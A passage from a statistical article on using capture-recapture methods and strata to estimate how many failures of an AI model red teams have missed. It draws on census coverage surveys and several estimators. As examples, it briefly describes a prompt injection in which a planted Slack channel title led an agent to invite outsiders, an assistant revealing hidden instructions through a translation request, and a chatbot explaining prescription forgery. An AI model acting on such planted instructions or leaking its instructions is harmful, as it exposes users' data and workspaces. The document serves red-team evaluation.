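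More testers help most in the hard stratum. Of the 140 failures the five teams found together, 41 would be expected to be hard ones, including 33 singletons and seven doubletons. Chao's estimator with the correction for the number of testers gives 41 + 0.8 × 33² / 14, or about 103. Adding 100 for the easy stratum brings the total to about 203, compared with 161 without strata. Seven doubletons are still few to rely on. With five, the hard stratum's estimate would be 128, and with ten it would be 95.

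### Census coverage surveys

The United States Census Bureau has used strata on a far larger scale to estimate how many people its censuses missed. After the census, it surveys sample areas separately and matches the people it finds there to the census records, so the census and the survey serve as the two lists. The Bureau calls its groups *post-strata* because it assigns people to them by the characteristics recorded in the data. Red teams would also have to group failures by their recorded characteristics, since nobody can classify a failure before finding it.

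*A.C.E. Revision II Estimation*, by Bell, Griffin and colleagues, describes the method for the revised estimates of the 2000 census. (A.C.E. stands for Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation, the name of the survey.) The paper defines a post-stratum as a group of people assumed to have the same chance of being counted. The survey data had 480 post-strata, based on age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, home ownership, region, metropolitan area size, the type of census enumeration and the local rate at which people returned census forms. The survey covered more than 700,000 people, an average of over 1,400 per post-stratum.

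The Bureau still had to merge some groups. It normally divided each of the 64 combinations of the other characteristics into eight cells by age and sex, but it divided eight of them into only four. Bell reports that 11 of the 116 groups in the 1990 survey combined Black people with others, in areas where the Bureau expected too few Black or Hispanic residents for a separate estimate. The Bureau also merged 15 individual post-strata across age or sex, usually because the sample was too small. Most of these mergers combined men aged 65 and over with women of the same age.

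Bell found that even after the mergers, about a third of the 1990 tables had a negative estimate of the number of people whom the census counted but the survey would have missed. The estimates could be negative because each was the difference between two other estimates with their own sampling errors. The standard formula does not use this number directly, so its totals were still usable, but Bell considered the negative estimates a significant limitation of his analysis of correlation bias.

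For the 2000 revision, the Bureau used a different set of 525 post-strata to estimate how many census records were correct. The characteristics that predict whether a record is correct, such as whether a neighbour answered for the household, are not necessarily those that predict whether the census reaches someone. Similarly, in automated red-teaming, the failures most likely to be spurious need not be the hardest to find, so correcting for false findings may require its own strata.

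### The bias that remained

Hundreds of post-strata did not remove all the correlation bias, judging by a comparison with *demographic analysis*, which estimates the population from records of births, deaths and migration instead of counting it. For 1990, it put the number of Black men aged 20 to 29 at 90 for every 100 Black women of the same age. The census had counted 83, and the stratified estimate, meant to correct the census, gave 81. The totals for women agreed much better, so the most likely explanation was that the census and the survey had missed many of the same men. Bell calls correlation bias a leading explanation but notes that errors in any of the three sources could also have contributed.

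Demographic totals have errors too, especially from undocumented immigration, emigration and unregistered births. Most of these errors seem to affect men and women about equally, so they largely cancel out in the ratio of men to women. The Bureau therefore used the ratio, multiplying the estimated total for each group of men by the factor that brought the ratio into line with the demographic records. *A.C.E. Revision II* (Shores, 2002) gives the results for 2000.

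| Men | Per 100 women, survey estimate | Per 100 women, demographic analysis | Correction factor | Men added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 18–29 | 83 | 90 | 1.08 | 208,150 |
| Black, 30–49 | 81 | 89 | 1.10 | 446,904 |
| Black, 50 and over | 72 | 76 | 1.05 | 149,723 |
| Non-Black, 18–29 | 105 | 104 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Non-Black, 30–49 | 99 | 101 | 1.02 | 576,701 |
| Non-Black, 50 and over | 85 | 86 | 1.01 | 320,698 |

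The correction added about 1.7 million men, raising the total for Black men by 8 percent and the total for other men by 1 percent. Shores notes that the model behind the correction can be derived by supposing that each male post-stratum contains some people who are easy to count and some who are hard to count, as in the invented model with 200 failures.

The correction assumes that women and children have no correlation bias, and that men of the same race and age group have the same percentage bias in every post-stratum. These assumptions cannot be tested using the lists. For non-Black men under 30, the records implied slightly fewer men than the survey did. Shores considered this comparison suspect, and the Bureau made no correction for the group.

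Bell had already tried four ways of distributing the missing men among the post-strata in the 1990 data. All four matched the national ratios but gave different results for individual post-strata, and he could not tell from the data which was right. One of them assumed that the cross-product ratio was the same in every post-stratum for men of a given race and age. Bell pointed out that the usual method makes an even stronger assumption, that the ratio equals 1 everywhere.

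His estimates of that ratio were large. For Black men aged 30 to 44 it was 3.2, almost the same as the 3.3 for the invented model without strata. But correcting the sex ratio raised the estimated number of these men by only about 8 percent, while the estimate for the invented model has to rise by half to reach the true total. The bias is proportional to the number that both lists missed, and a census misses relatively few people. Red teams that miss half the failures can therefore expect a larger error from equally imperfect strata.

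Bell also warns against measuring the cross-product ratio for a whole population and then applying it within strata, because that corrects the same bias twice. In the red-team example, the estimate for each stratum is already correct, and multiplying its estimated number of missed failures by 3.3 would raise the total from 200 to 423. Bell calls this "reverse correlation bias" and thinks it probably made some earlier undercount estimates too high.

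Outside information doesn't always change the result. Bell reports that when statisticians applied a similar sex-ratio method to the 1986 Australian census, the totals barely changed because the survey's ratios were already mostly adequate. In the United States, the Census Bureau described the revised 2000 estimates as a dramatic improvement but decided against using them as the base for its later population estimates, partly because it was uncertain about the adjustment for correlation bias. The Bureau also had birth and death records to use, but nobody keeps a comparable register of an AI model's failures.

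### Modelling detectability instead of grouping it

Some characteristics don't divide naturally into groups. A failure might take anywhere from one message to 50 to trigger, and dividing that range into strata either groups very different failures together or leaves some strata nearly empty. An analyst can instead fit a smooth curve relating such characteristics, which statisticians call *covariates*, to the chance of detection. Huggins (1989) and Alho (1990) developed models of this kind, which allow for the fact that the data include only cases found at least once. With a curve, data on failures that take 20 messages help to estimate the detectability of those that take 25, but there is a risk that the curve has the wrong shape.

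The calculation weights each failure found by one divided by the probability that at least one team would find it. In the running example, that probability is 0.84 for an easy failure and 0.19 for a hard one. The two teams together found 84 easy failures and 19 hard ones, so the total is 84 / 0.84 + 19 / 0.19 = 200. Using two strata is equivalent to using a model with one covariate that takes two values.

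We have to estimate the probabilities from the lists. Among the failures with the same covariates that at least one team found, let q₁ be the share that team 1 found, q₂ the share that team 2 found and q₁₂ the share that both found. The probability that at least one team finds a failure with those covariates is then q₁₂ / (q₁q₂). For the easy failures, q₁ and q₂ are both 60/84 and q₁₂ is 36/84, which gives the correct value of 0.84.

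This step is valid only if the two lists are independent among cases with the same covariates. Das and colleagues write the assumption as

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x, Y₂ = 1) = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x, Y₂ = 0).

Here X stands for the covariates and x for particular values of them. Y₁ is 1 if the case is on list 1 and 0 otherwise, and Y₂ is defined the same way for list 2. For red teams, the assumption means that among failures with the same recorded characteristics, team 1 is just as likely to find one that team 2 found as one that team 2 missed. The method also needs q₁₂ to be above zero for every covariate value that occurs among the failures found. If the cybersecurity experts never looked at medical failures, no model could estimate the medical total from the overlap between them and the doctors.

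In *drpop*, a guide to their software for the method, Das and Kennedy (2021) illustrate the assumption with patient lists from two hospitals. If the lists are correlated only because people go to the nearer hospital, they are independent among patients who live in the same place, so location is the covariate to record.

With many covariates, it is hard to know what shape the curves for q₁, q₂ and q₁₂ should have. Machine-learning methods can fit flexible curves, but their errors carry over into the total if an analyst simply inserts the fitted values into the formula. Das and colleagues developed a *doubly robust* estimator that largely cancels those errors. It replaces each failure's weight with

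(q₁q₂ / q₁₂) × (Y₁ / q₁ + Y₂ / q₂ − Y₁Y₂ / q₁₂)

and adds up the results. If the fitted values are right, the second bracket averages 1 and changes nothing. If they are wrong, it pulls the total back towards the truth. Suppose a program puts q₁ for the easy failures at 0.80 instead of 0.71. Inserting this into the simple formula gives 112 easy failures, while the doubly robust estimator gives exactly 100. If the error is in q₁₂ instead, with 0.50 in place of 0.43, the simple formula gives 86 and the doubly robust one gives 98.

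The remaining error depends on products of the individual errors, so it is small if the program has good estimates of either q₁ or q₂, and of either q₁₂ or the probability of being found. The advantage is less clear with exactly two lists, because every case found must be on at least one of them. This means that q₁ + q₂ − q₁₂ = 1, so a program that gets two of these values right can work out the third.

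Even a robust estimator is imprecise when the overlap is small. Das and colleagues calculated the lowest variance that any estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. This minimum rises when cases are hard to find, when few are on both lists and when the chance of being found varies a lot. For the running example, their formula implies a standard error of about 5 for the easy failures and 88 for the hard ones. The second figure is rough because the lists contain only 19 hard failures, but it indicates how little two teams can reveal about failures they rarely find. Chapman's estimator varies less in exchange for a downward bias.

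Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, consider conditional independence a strict assumption because it implies that someone has measured every relevant characteristic. They propose a weaker assumption for studies with more than two lists. In its simplest form, two of the lists must be independent only among cases that share the same measured characteristics and do not appear on any other list. With five red teams, an analyst would set aside every failure that team 3, 4 or 5 found, use teams 1 and 2 to estimate how many other failures there are, and then add the ones set aside.

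In the running example, this method gives about 161 if the analyst has no covariates, which is higher than the 132 from two lists but still too low. It matches Chao's estimate because, when the teams are equally good, both calculations extrapolate from the failures that only one or two teams found. The three extra teams remove most of the easy failures, but about six remain among some 73 hard ones, which is enough to inflate the overlap between teams 1 and 2. Recording whether each failure is easy or hard would bring the estimate back to 200.

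Dividing failures by type, the most obvious covariate to record, may leave much of the bias in place. In PROBE, two runs of the same agent agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers, even when Paina and colleagues compared only bugs of the same type. If any of that agreement arose because some bugs of a given type were easier for the agent to find than others, adding up separate estimates for all 28 types would still undercount the bugs.

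## How can strata be defined for kinds of failure nobody has seen before?

The Census Bureau could place everyone it found in a post-stratum because everyone has an age, a sex and a home. But a list of failure types covers only the failures known when it was written, and the next red team may find one that fits none of the types. Unfamiliar failures are often hard to find, since testers tend to notice and name the easy ones early. They therefore matter most when estimating the number of hard-to-find failures, which is already the weakest part of the estimate.

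*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that red-teams AI agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. In a test version of the workplace chat service Slack, the program put its instructions in the title of a channel that contained no messages. The agent took outsiders' email addresses from the title and invited those people to the workspace. A taxonomy written with emails and attachments in mind would have no place for this failure.

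Strata can be defined by characteristics that every failure has, such as how many messages and tools it takes to trigger and how much checking it takes to notice. These strata can include failures that nobody has named yet.

### What makes a characteristic usable

The characteristic that defines the strata must belong to the failure, not to the search that found it. Suppose an analyst sorts failures by whether an automated tool found them, and only team 1 uses such tools. In the running example, one stratum holds team 1's 70 failures, 37 of which team 2 also found, and the other holds the 33 that only team 2 found. Chapman's formula gives 70 for the first stratum and 33 for the second. The total is 103, the number already found, so the estimate includes no unseen failures.

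The same problem can arise less obviously. A transcript may show a failure after 40 messages because the tester wandered off topic, when four would have been enough. The transcript's length then reflects how the tester worked, so describing the failure itself requires finding the shortest conversation that still triggers it.

Whoever assigns the strata should not know which teams found each failure. The characteristic that defines the strata must also predict how easily each team finds a failure, but it doesn't have to cause the difference. For example, in *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took results from 100 machine-learning papers and estimated how much computing time it would take to reproduce each one, then asked four AI agents to try. In the group with the highest estimates, one of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 72 of the other 352. The agents used only 6 percent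 of the computing time allowed for that group, so a shortage of computing time cannot explain the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers were more complex.

They also sorted the papers by what the authors had released. The best agent in each group reproduced 41 percent of the papers with code, data and a trained model, 27 percent of those without the trained model and 15 percent of those without code. Reproducing a paper is a different task from finding a failure, but these groupings have the properties a stratum needs, because the researchers could determine them from the papers beforehand and they predicted success.

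### Four ways to describe a failure

The table applies four possible bases for strata to the channel-title failure.

| Basis | What the analyst records | Channel-title failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | What went wrong in the end | Outsiders were invited to a private workspace |
| Point of entry | Where the triggering content came in | The title of a channel |
| Conditions needed | What has to be in place to trigger it | A planted title, an ordinary request and a tool that sends invitations |
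| What it takes to notice | What a tester has to examine | The invitations sent, as well as the reply |

Harm is a natural basis for defining strata when a company's policies list forbidden outcomes. Most new failures fit under some broad heading, such as giving access to the wrong person. But some failures are easier to find than others that cause the same harm. The pharmacy chatbot explained how to forge a prescription when asked to do so in a short story, which many testers would try, and when asked to do so in Welsh, which few would. A stratum for forged prescriptions would include both failures.

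The *ASPIRE* results make it possible to compare the other bases. *ASPIRE* counts each distinct combination of consequence (the harm), method (how the instruction is disguised) and environment (where the agent reads it) as one vulnerability. Its program found 96 vulnerabilities, which covered 43 consequences, six methods and 40 environments.

Using all three categories at once would give 10,320 possible strata, each of which could, by definition, hold only one vulnerability. Strata defined by consequence would average two vulnerabilities each. Strata defined by method would be large enough, averaging 16, but the attacker partly chooses the method. If one repair would stop the same instruction in two disguises, they count as one failure under the repair test, and that failure has no single method.

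Environment is a point of entry, and it did little to separate easy cases from hard ones in these tests. The program succeeded through every environment in a separate list of 27, and it exploited 60 of the 61 tools that agents use to read content. (He and colleagues do not explain why they count 27 environments in one place and 40 in another.) When nearly every category has been reached, an analyst has little reason to expect large differences in detectability between categories, although reaching every entry point at least once does not prove that the failures behind them are equally detectable.

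The result was different for tools that change something, such as those that send an email or move money. The program exploited 25 of 27 on a benchmark with fairly direct tasks, but only 27 of 63 on one where many actions require several earlier steps. He and colleagues attribute the gap to these preconditions. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the 36 tools the program never exploited may be safe and the benchmarks differ in other ways too. It is still a reason to record conditions, which can be recorded from the program's report on each vulnerability because the report traces the sequence of tool calls from the planted text to the harm.

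*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines how well a language-model judge detected failures by an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The judge scored the agent's test conversations, and people then reviewed the full transcripts. The judge was moderately good at catching defects visible in one reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It rarely caught items added to a customer's basket without being ordered, which it could detect only by comparing replies. It almost never caught problems that depended on the whole conversation, such as the agent losing track of which order a customer was confirming.

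An incorrect price is an exception. It appears in a single reply, but the judge seldom caught it because doing so meant comparing the price with the contents of the basket. What a tester must check may therefore be a better predictor of detectability than the number of messages. This evidence comes from the company's own ratings of a few defects in one product. The bugs in PROBE suggest the same pattern, since agents reading code rarely found bugs that someone has to see on a screen.

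Analysts can best stratify new kinds of failure by the conditions that trigger them and by what it takes to notice them. They can count the messages, tools and earlier steps a failure requires without having a name for it. They can also record whether triggering or recognising it takes a specialist, such as a pharmacist who knows that a recommended dose is dangerous.

These counts can mislead, because a failure that occurs only when a message contains one particular rare word takes a single message but is nearly impossible to find. Analysts should also record how exact the triggering input has to be. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, experts score each vulnerability from 1 to 10 for "breadth", meaning how easily similar prompts trigger it, and for how consistently it recurs. Someone outside the teams could measure breadth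 by running 20 paraphrases of each reported prompt and counting how many trigger the failure. Detectability also depends on how the teams search. A program that always holds 50-message conversations may easily find a failure that takes 30 messages, so analysts should consider the teams' methods when choosing the dividing lines between strata.

Estimates from small strata are unreliable, so there should probably be only two or three strata. One could hold failures that a single ordinary message triggers and a single reply reveals, and another could hold failures that are harder to trigger or notice. In the invented shop, the first group would include the assistant revealing its hidden instructions when a customer asks it to translate them. The double refund would go in the second group because triggering it takes two identical emails and noticing it requires checking the payment records.

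### When the list of types is fixed

Many red-teaming exercises start with a fixed taxonomy and file every finding under one of its categories. This makes results comparable, but an unfamiliar failure has to go in the nearest category even if it fits poorly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* reports 47 vulnerabilities, including 12 "novel attack patterns", and places all 47 in the six categories the researchers started with. The 12 may fit those categories well, but the counts by category would look the same if they didn't.

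In the ordering-agent study, the judge's categories fit the failures badly. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Of the 30 systematic problems that reviewers confirmed, 15 belonged to areas with no category, such as keeping track of the basket or handling allergies. The judge often flagged such problems anyway, but in 220 conversations it filed 113 of its 114 notes about baskets or order confirmations under brand voice. A stratum based on the brand-voice category would have contained mostly other kinds of problem.

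In one batch, reviewers found nine systematic problems, and the automated check caught two of them. With so few problems, the 95 percent interval for the share caught runs from 6 to 55 percent. Missing categories explain only part of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues found that the pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. Adding the right categories would therefore have labelled the problems correctly without catching any more of them.

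A taxonomy can also narrow the search. The program built by He and colleagues found 24 distinct vulnerabilities when restricted to attacks it had listed before testing began, and 96 when it could also propose new consequences. Two testers who work from the same list may therefore miss the same failures. To check their data, Zhang and colleagues had two people read 80 conversations using a shared codebook. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 17 conversations with defects, one more than the 16 the readers found together. That estimate would leave out any kind of defect that the codebook led both readers to overlook.

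### A separate stratum for each new type

An alternative is to create a new category whenever a failure fits none of the old ones. The program from He et al. has sensible rules for this. It may add a consequence only if no existing one means the same thing, and it must define the consequence by what changes in the world, not by which tool the agent uses. Rules like these prevent duplicates, but a stratum for a new type will usually be too small for the formula to work.

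When only one team finds failures of a new type, Chapman's formula gives a total equal to the number that team found. If team 1 finds one and team 2 finds none, for example, the estimate is 2 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 1. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* reports a similar result. The automated method found five cases of "chain-of-thought manipulation", which exploits a model's visible reasoning, and the human experts found none. Chapman's formula would give a total of five even if the model had 600 such failures.

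Splitting the hard stratum finely therefore lowers its estimate. On average, Chapman's formula counts the failures that both teams missed only when the teams share at least one failure in the same stratum. In a type with K hard failures, each has an 81 percent chance of escaping both teams, and the chance that none of the other K − 1 is on both lists is 0.99 to the power K − 1. The average estimate for the type is therefore

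K × (1 − 0.81 × 0.99ᴷ⁻¹).

The table applies this to the 100 hard failures in the running example.

| How the 100 hard failures are divided | Average estimated total |
|---|---|
| One stratum of 100 | 70 |
| 2 types of 50 | 50 |
| 5 types of 20 | 33 |
| 10 types of 10 | 26 |
| 50 types of 2 | 20 |
| 100 types of 1 | 19 |

The two teams together find an average of 19 hard failures, so the estimate in the last row is just the number found. (The 70 in the first row is slightly lower than the 74 given earlier because the lengths of the lists now vary too.) A detailed taxonomy may help developers repair the failures, but the estimate needs a much coarser one.

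### A shared stratum for everything else

Putting all the unfamiliar failures in one stratum called "other" avoids tiny strata and keeps every finding in the count. But these failures have only their unfamiliarity in common. Some are new because they are hard to find, while others are new only because the company launched a feature last week, and any tester would find them within minutes. A stratum that mixes 100 hard failures with 20 easy ones would give an estimate of 59 instead of 120.

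A few easy failures distort the estimate so much because they make up most of the overlap. The next table shows how the example's total of 200 changes when the analyst puts some failures in the wrong stratum, regardless of who found them.

| Share in the wrong stratum | Errors in both directions | Only easy failures misplaced | Only hard failures misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 181 | 182 | 199 |
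| 5% | 153 | 155 | 197 |
| 10% | 143 | 146 | 193 |
| 20% | 136 | 139 | 186 |

Putting 5 percent of each kind in the wrong stratum removes more than two thirds of the benefit of stratifying. With 20 percent misplaced, the estimate is 136, hardly better than the 132 from a single calculation. Easy failures in the hard stratum cause nearly all the harm. If five easy failures are misplaced, each team would find three of them, and 1.8 would be on both lists on average. This raises the hard stratum's overlap from 1 to 2.8. Hard failures in the easy stratum have little effect on its overlap, and the estimate misses only some of them.

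An analyst who can't decide where a failure belongs should therefore put it with the easy ones, because unfamiliarity alone is not enough reason to call a failure hard. It would be better to divide the "other" failures as the rest are divided, by the conditions that produce them and how easy they are to notice. A separate "other" stratum would then be unnecessary.

An accuracy of 95 percent may be difficult to achieve. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to label the main reason each attempted reproduction succeeded or failed. They had to reread 36 of the 372 labelled attempts because the label was not one of their nine official ones or contradicted the recorded result. This suggests that a second person should check the labels, although 36 in 372 is not an error rate for sorting failures by difficulty.

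### Categories that require two sightings

Salunkhe and colleagues added a new label only when at least two attempts showed the same problem. Zhang and colleagues recorded a problem as systematic only if it recurred, and left out single occurrences. Both rules suit a study of common problems because they keep the list short and exclude flukes.

In a capture-recapture count, a rule like this could remove the most informative failures. If a category requires findings from two teams and the analyst leaves out uncategorized failures, new failures that only one team found disappear from the table. If the analyst applied this rule to all 140 failures that the five teams found, the 40 singletons would go, leaving 100. Without singletons, Chao's estimator and the first-order jackknife would both give a total of 100, although the model has 200. The second-order jackknife would give 86.5, fewer than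 the 100 still in the table.

A reproduction rule can screen out flukes without this effect, because it requires only that a reported prompt work again, whether or not another team found it. A failure that passes should enter the table immediately, even if nobody names it for months.

### Grouping the failures afterwards

Analysts can also wait until testing is over, then read all the findings and group similar ones. This can reveal types of failure that nobody anticipated. However, analysts may be tempted to use the overlap to decide which failures are easy to find, which would be a serious mistake.

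Suppose an analyst calls a failure easy if both teams found it and hard if only one did. The easy stratum has 37 failures on each list, all of them in common, so its estimated total is 37. The hard stratum has 33 on each list and none in common, for which Chapman's formula gives 1,155, bringing the combined estimate to 1,192. Sorting the same two lists by whether team 1 found each failure gave 103. Wohlin and others had a milder version of this problem with their planted spelling and grammar errors.

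Hindsight can have the same effect on a careful analyst. A failure seems obvious once we know that both teams found it, so it is natural to reclassify it as easy. In the running example, the two teams share one hard failure, and Chapman's formula gives a total of about 60 for the hard stratum. Moving that failure to the easy stratum leaves nine hard failures on each list and none in common, which raises the estimate to 99. This is almost exactly right, but only by chance, because the same lists would give 99 even if there were only 40 hard failures.

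To keep the overlap from influencing the strata, someone can define them without seeing the teams' names or the overlap, and before anyone calculates totals. Alternatively, the analyst can define them using the findings of an earlier exercise. Statistical models can also infer strata from the pattern of detections, but they need assumptions about how detectability varies.

### Borrowing information from other types

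Partial pooling is a compromise between giving each type of failure its own stratum and combining all types into one. It estimates a detectability for every type, but pulls each estimate towards the average for a larger group of types. The estimate for a type with many findings stays close to that type's own data, while the estimate for a type with one finding comes almost entirely from the group. This avoids concluding that a new type found once has no failures left to find.

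The result then depends heavily on which group supplies the average. In the running example, if we pool the new type with all the failures, the detection rate is 53 percent, the rate at which team 2 repeated team 1's findings. The chance that at least one team finds a given failure is then 1 − 0.47², or 78 percent, so a single finding represents about 1.3 failures. If we pool the new type only with the hard failures, the rate is 10 percent, the chance that at least one team finds a given failure is 19 percent, and a single finding represents about 5.3 failures. The analyst still has to judge how hard the new failure is to find in order to choose a group, so partial pooling works best among types with similar conditions.

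### Types that nobody found

If neither team finds any failures of a given type, Chapman's formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0. This estimate is weak evidence that there are none, especially for rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.1 percent as if it is 0.05 percent. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent.

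An analyst who adds up estimates by type leaves out every type that neither team has found. Suppose the 100 hard failures in the running example consist of 50 types with two failures each. There is a 66 percent chance that both teams miss any given type, so they would miss about 33 of the 50. A single stratum for demanding failures can account for the missed types, because its estimate covers all similarly detectable failures, whether or not anyone has found their type.

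This works less well for types of failure that are much harder to find than the rest of their stratum. If the model had 50 more failures, each with a detectability of 0.01, there would be a 37 percent chance that neither team found any of them. Putting them in their own stratum would add only about one failure to the estimated total on average. Including them in the hard stratum would raise its estimate from 100 to about 110, when the true number is 150. If they were in a blind spot, no choice of strata would add them to the estimate.

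## What can be concluded when differences in detectability stay unmeasured?

Stratifying corrects the bias only if someone has recorded a characteristic that separates easy failures from hard ones. Suppose nobody has, and the company has only the two lists of 70 failures each, with 37 in common. If each failure is equally detectable by both teams, the lists give only two equations, N × E[p] = 70 and N × E[p²] = 37. The total number of failures, N, and the distribution of the detection probability, p, are both unknown, so very different models fit the data.

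| Failures in the model | Detectability for each team |
|---|---|
| 132 | All at 0.53 |
| 200 | 100 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.1 |
| 400 | About 101 at 0.60 and 299 at 0.03 |
| 1,000 | About 101 at 0.61 and 899 at 0.01 |

Every row produces two lists of about 70 failures with an overlap of about 37. If the teams are interchangeable and there are N failures in total, the chance that a team finds a given failure averages 70 / N, and the square of that chance averages 37 / N. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 37 / N is at least (70 / N)², and N is at least 70² / 37, or 132. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, so for interchangeable teams it is the smallest total that fits. There is no largest total, since we can always add failures that the teams almost never find. If the teams may differ in which failures they find easily, smaller totals fit too, down to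 the 103 failures already found.

### Why more testers do not settle it

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, credit Link with showing in 2003 that simple models of varying detectability can predict almost identical counts and still imply completely different numbers of missed cases. A proof by Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues contains a recipe for pairs of populations whose expected counts match exactly. Applied to three interchangeable teams, it gives these two models:

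| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 140 | 160 |
| Detectability | 120 at 0.4, 20 at 0.8 | 80 at 0.2, 80 at 0.6 |
| Found by exactly one team | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Found by exactly two teams | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Found by all three teams | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Found by no team | 26.1 | 46.1 |

No analysis of the three lists could distinguish A from B, even if chance played no part. The recipe works for any number of teams, but with five teams, the two totals it produces differ by only about 3 percent.

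Adding teams raises the lower bound on the total number of failures. If the counts in the running example exactly equalled their expected values, the smallest total that fits would be 132 with two teams, 141 with three and 200 with four. But real counts vary by chance, and adding teams never gives an upper bound. If the example had 1,000 more failures, each with a detectability of 0.001, the true total would be 1,200, but five teams would find only about five of the extra failures, nearly all as singletons. The number of singletons would rise from about 40 to about 45, which is within its ordinary chance variation.

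### The assumption that supplies the total

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the probability of the data into two factors. The first describes which teams found each failure, given that at least one team did, and the detection table is good evidence about it. The second describes how many of the N failures the teams found, which depends on both N and π₀, the chance that every team misses a failure. The table has only one number for estimating both, the count of failures found. If five teams found 140 failures, there could be 200 in total with π₀ at 30 percent, or 1,400 with π₀ at 90 percent.

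In these terms, an identifying assumption is a rule for calculating π₀ from the pattern among the failures found. The total is then the number found divided by 1 − π₀.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much the choice of assumption matters using four lists that together name 4,400 civilians killed in Kosovo in 1999. Three lists come from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations. The original analysis used a common assumption about how all four lists interact, which gives 16,941 deaths (interval 5,304 to 28,579). Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume only that two of the interview lists were independent, which gives 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths (interval 8,074 to 11,308).

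They defend the second assumption by pointing out that the two organisations conducted interviews in similar places and that neither tried to include or avoid witnesses who had spoken to the other. They found the first assumption hard to argue for or against, because with four lists it concerns ratios of ratios of odds. They advise against publishing a total when nobody can justify an assumption from how the data arose. This advice is strict, but the Kosovo figures are a good reason to take it seriously.

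### Models that work without recorded strata

For red teams, a log-linear model like those Jones and colleagues fitted to records of drug users would predict the logarithm of each pattern's count from a constant and a term for every team, pair of teams, group of three and so on. With five teams that makes 32 terms for 31 observable patterns, so analysts usually set the highest-order interaction, the term for all the teams together, to zero. The estimated number of missed failures is then the product of the counts for every pattern with an odd number of finders, divided by the product of the counts for every observable pattern with an even number.

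For two teams the rule gives 33 × 33 / 37, or 29, the Lincoln-Petersen answer. For three it assumes that the *odds ratio* between teams 1 and 2 (the cross-product ratio used to study the census) is the same among the failures that team 3 found as among those it missed. In the running example, the odds ratio is 1.6 among the failures team 3 found and 3.9 among those it missed, so the assumption is false. Adding teams does not bring the answer closer to the truth:

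| Teams | Failures found | Not found, according to the rule | Not found, true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 103 | 29 | 97 |
| 3 | 121 | 34 | 79 |
| 4 | 132 | 85 | 68 |
| 5 | 140 | 333 | 60 |

These figures use exact expected counts. Rounding the five-team counts to the whole numbers in the original detection table changes the five-team figure from 333 to 491. In a real exercise with 140 failures spread over 31 patterns, at least one pattern would also be empty slightly more than half the time, and the rule would then give zero or fail. Analysts often respond by dropping more terms. They can test these extra restrictions against the data, unlike the identifying assumption, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that a wrong restriction can bias the estimated total by any amount.

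*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) compares this assumption with a version that sets the same interaction to zero in the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. In the running example, that changes the five-team estimate of missed failures from 333 to 27. Both versions fit the observed counts perfectly, and few people could say which better describes a group of red teams. The paper concludes that analysts should rely on a constraint only if the study's design makes it true.

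The conditional log-linear model of Dulce Rubio and Kennedy requires fewer non-empty patterns. Besides the two-team version already described, it lets the analyst choose a larger group of teams and assume that they have no highest-order interaction among the failures the other teams missed. Choosing three teams out of five requires seven non-empty patterns instead of 31. In the running example without covariates, choosing two teams gives an estimate of 22 missed failures, three gives 67 and four gives 166. The true number is 60, and the estimate of 67 is close to it by luck. If the easy failures had a detectability of 0.7 instead of 0.6, choosing three teams would give 133 when the true number was 59.

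*Latent-class models* also divide failures into strata, but they infer the strata from the detection table. They assume that every failure belongs to one of a few hidden classes and that the teams' detections are independent within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the data determine the total only if there are at least twice as many teams as classes, so two classes need four teams and three need six. With five teams, a two-class model would recover the total of 200 from the expected counts, because the example has two classes. If the AI system also had the 1,000 failures with a detectability of 0.001, the estimate would rise to only about 225.

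| Model | Assumption about the failures nobody found | Estimated number (true number 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear, five teams | Their number makes the five-way interaction zero | 333 |
| Conditional log-linear, two teams | Teams 1 and 2 are independent among failures the other three missed | 22 |
| Conditional log-linear, three teams | Teams 1, 2 and 3 have no three-way interaction among failures the other two missed | 67 |
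| Latent classes | They belong to the same two classes as the failures found | 60 |

A good fit cannot show which of these assumptions is right. Johndrow and colleagues describe a well-known dataset of 68 snowshoe hares caught over six trapping sessions, which earlier analysts had found several models fitted about equally well. A two-class model gave an estimated total of 76 hares, while a model with a smooth bell-shaped spread of catchability gave 92, with an interval from 75 to 153. The estimated number of hares never caught was therefore about 8 under the first model and about 24 under the second.

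The intervals can also be badly misleading. Johndrow and colleagues simulated populations of 2,000 with four lists and fitted three standard models, each of which assumes a particular shape for the spread of catchability. When the assumed shape was right, the 95 percent interval contained the true total 96 percent of the time. The shape was wrong in eight combinations. In one of these the interval contained the true total 70 percent of the time, in another 24 percent, and in the other six never. A more flexible model's intervals contained the true total at least 99 percent of the time, but many were extremely wide.

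### Reading Chao's estimate as a lower bound

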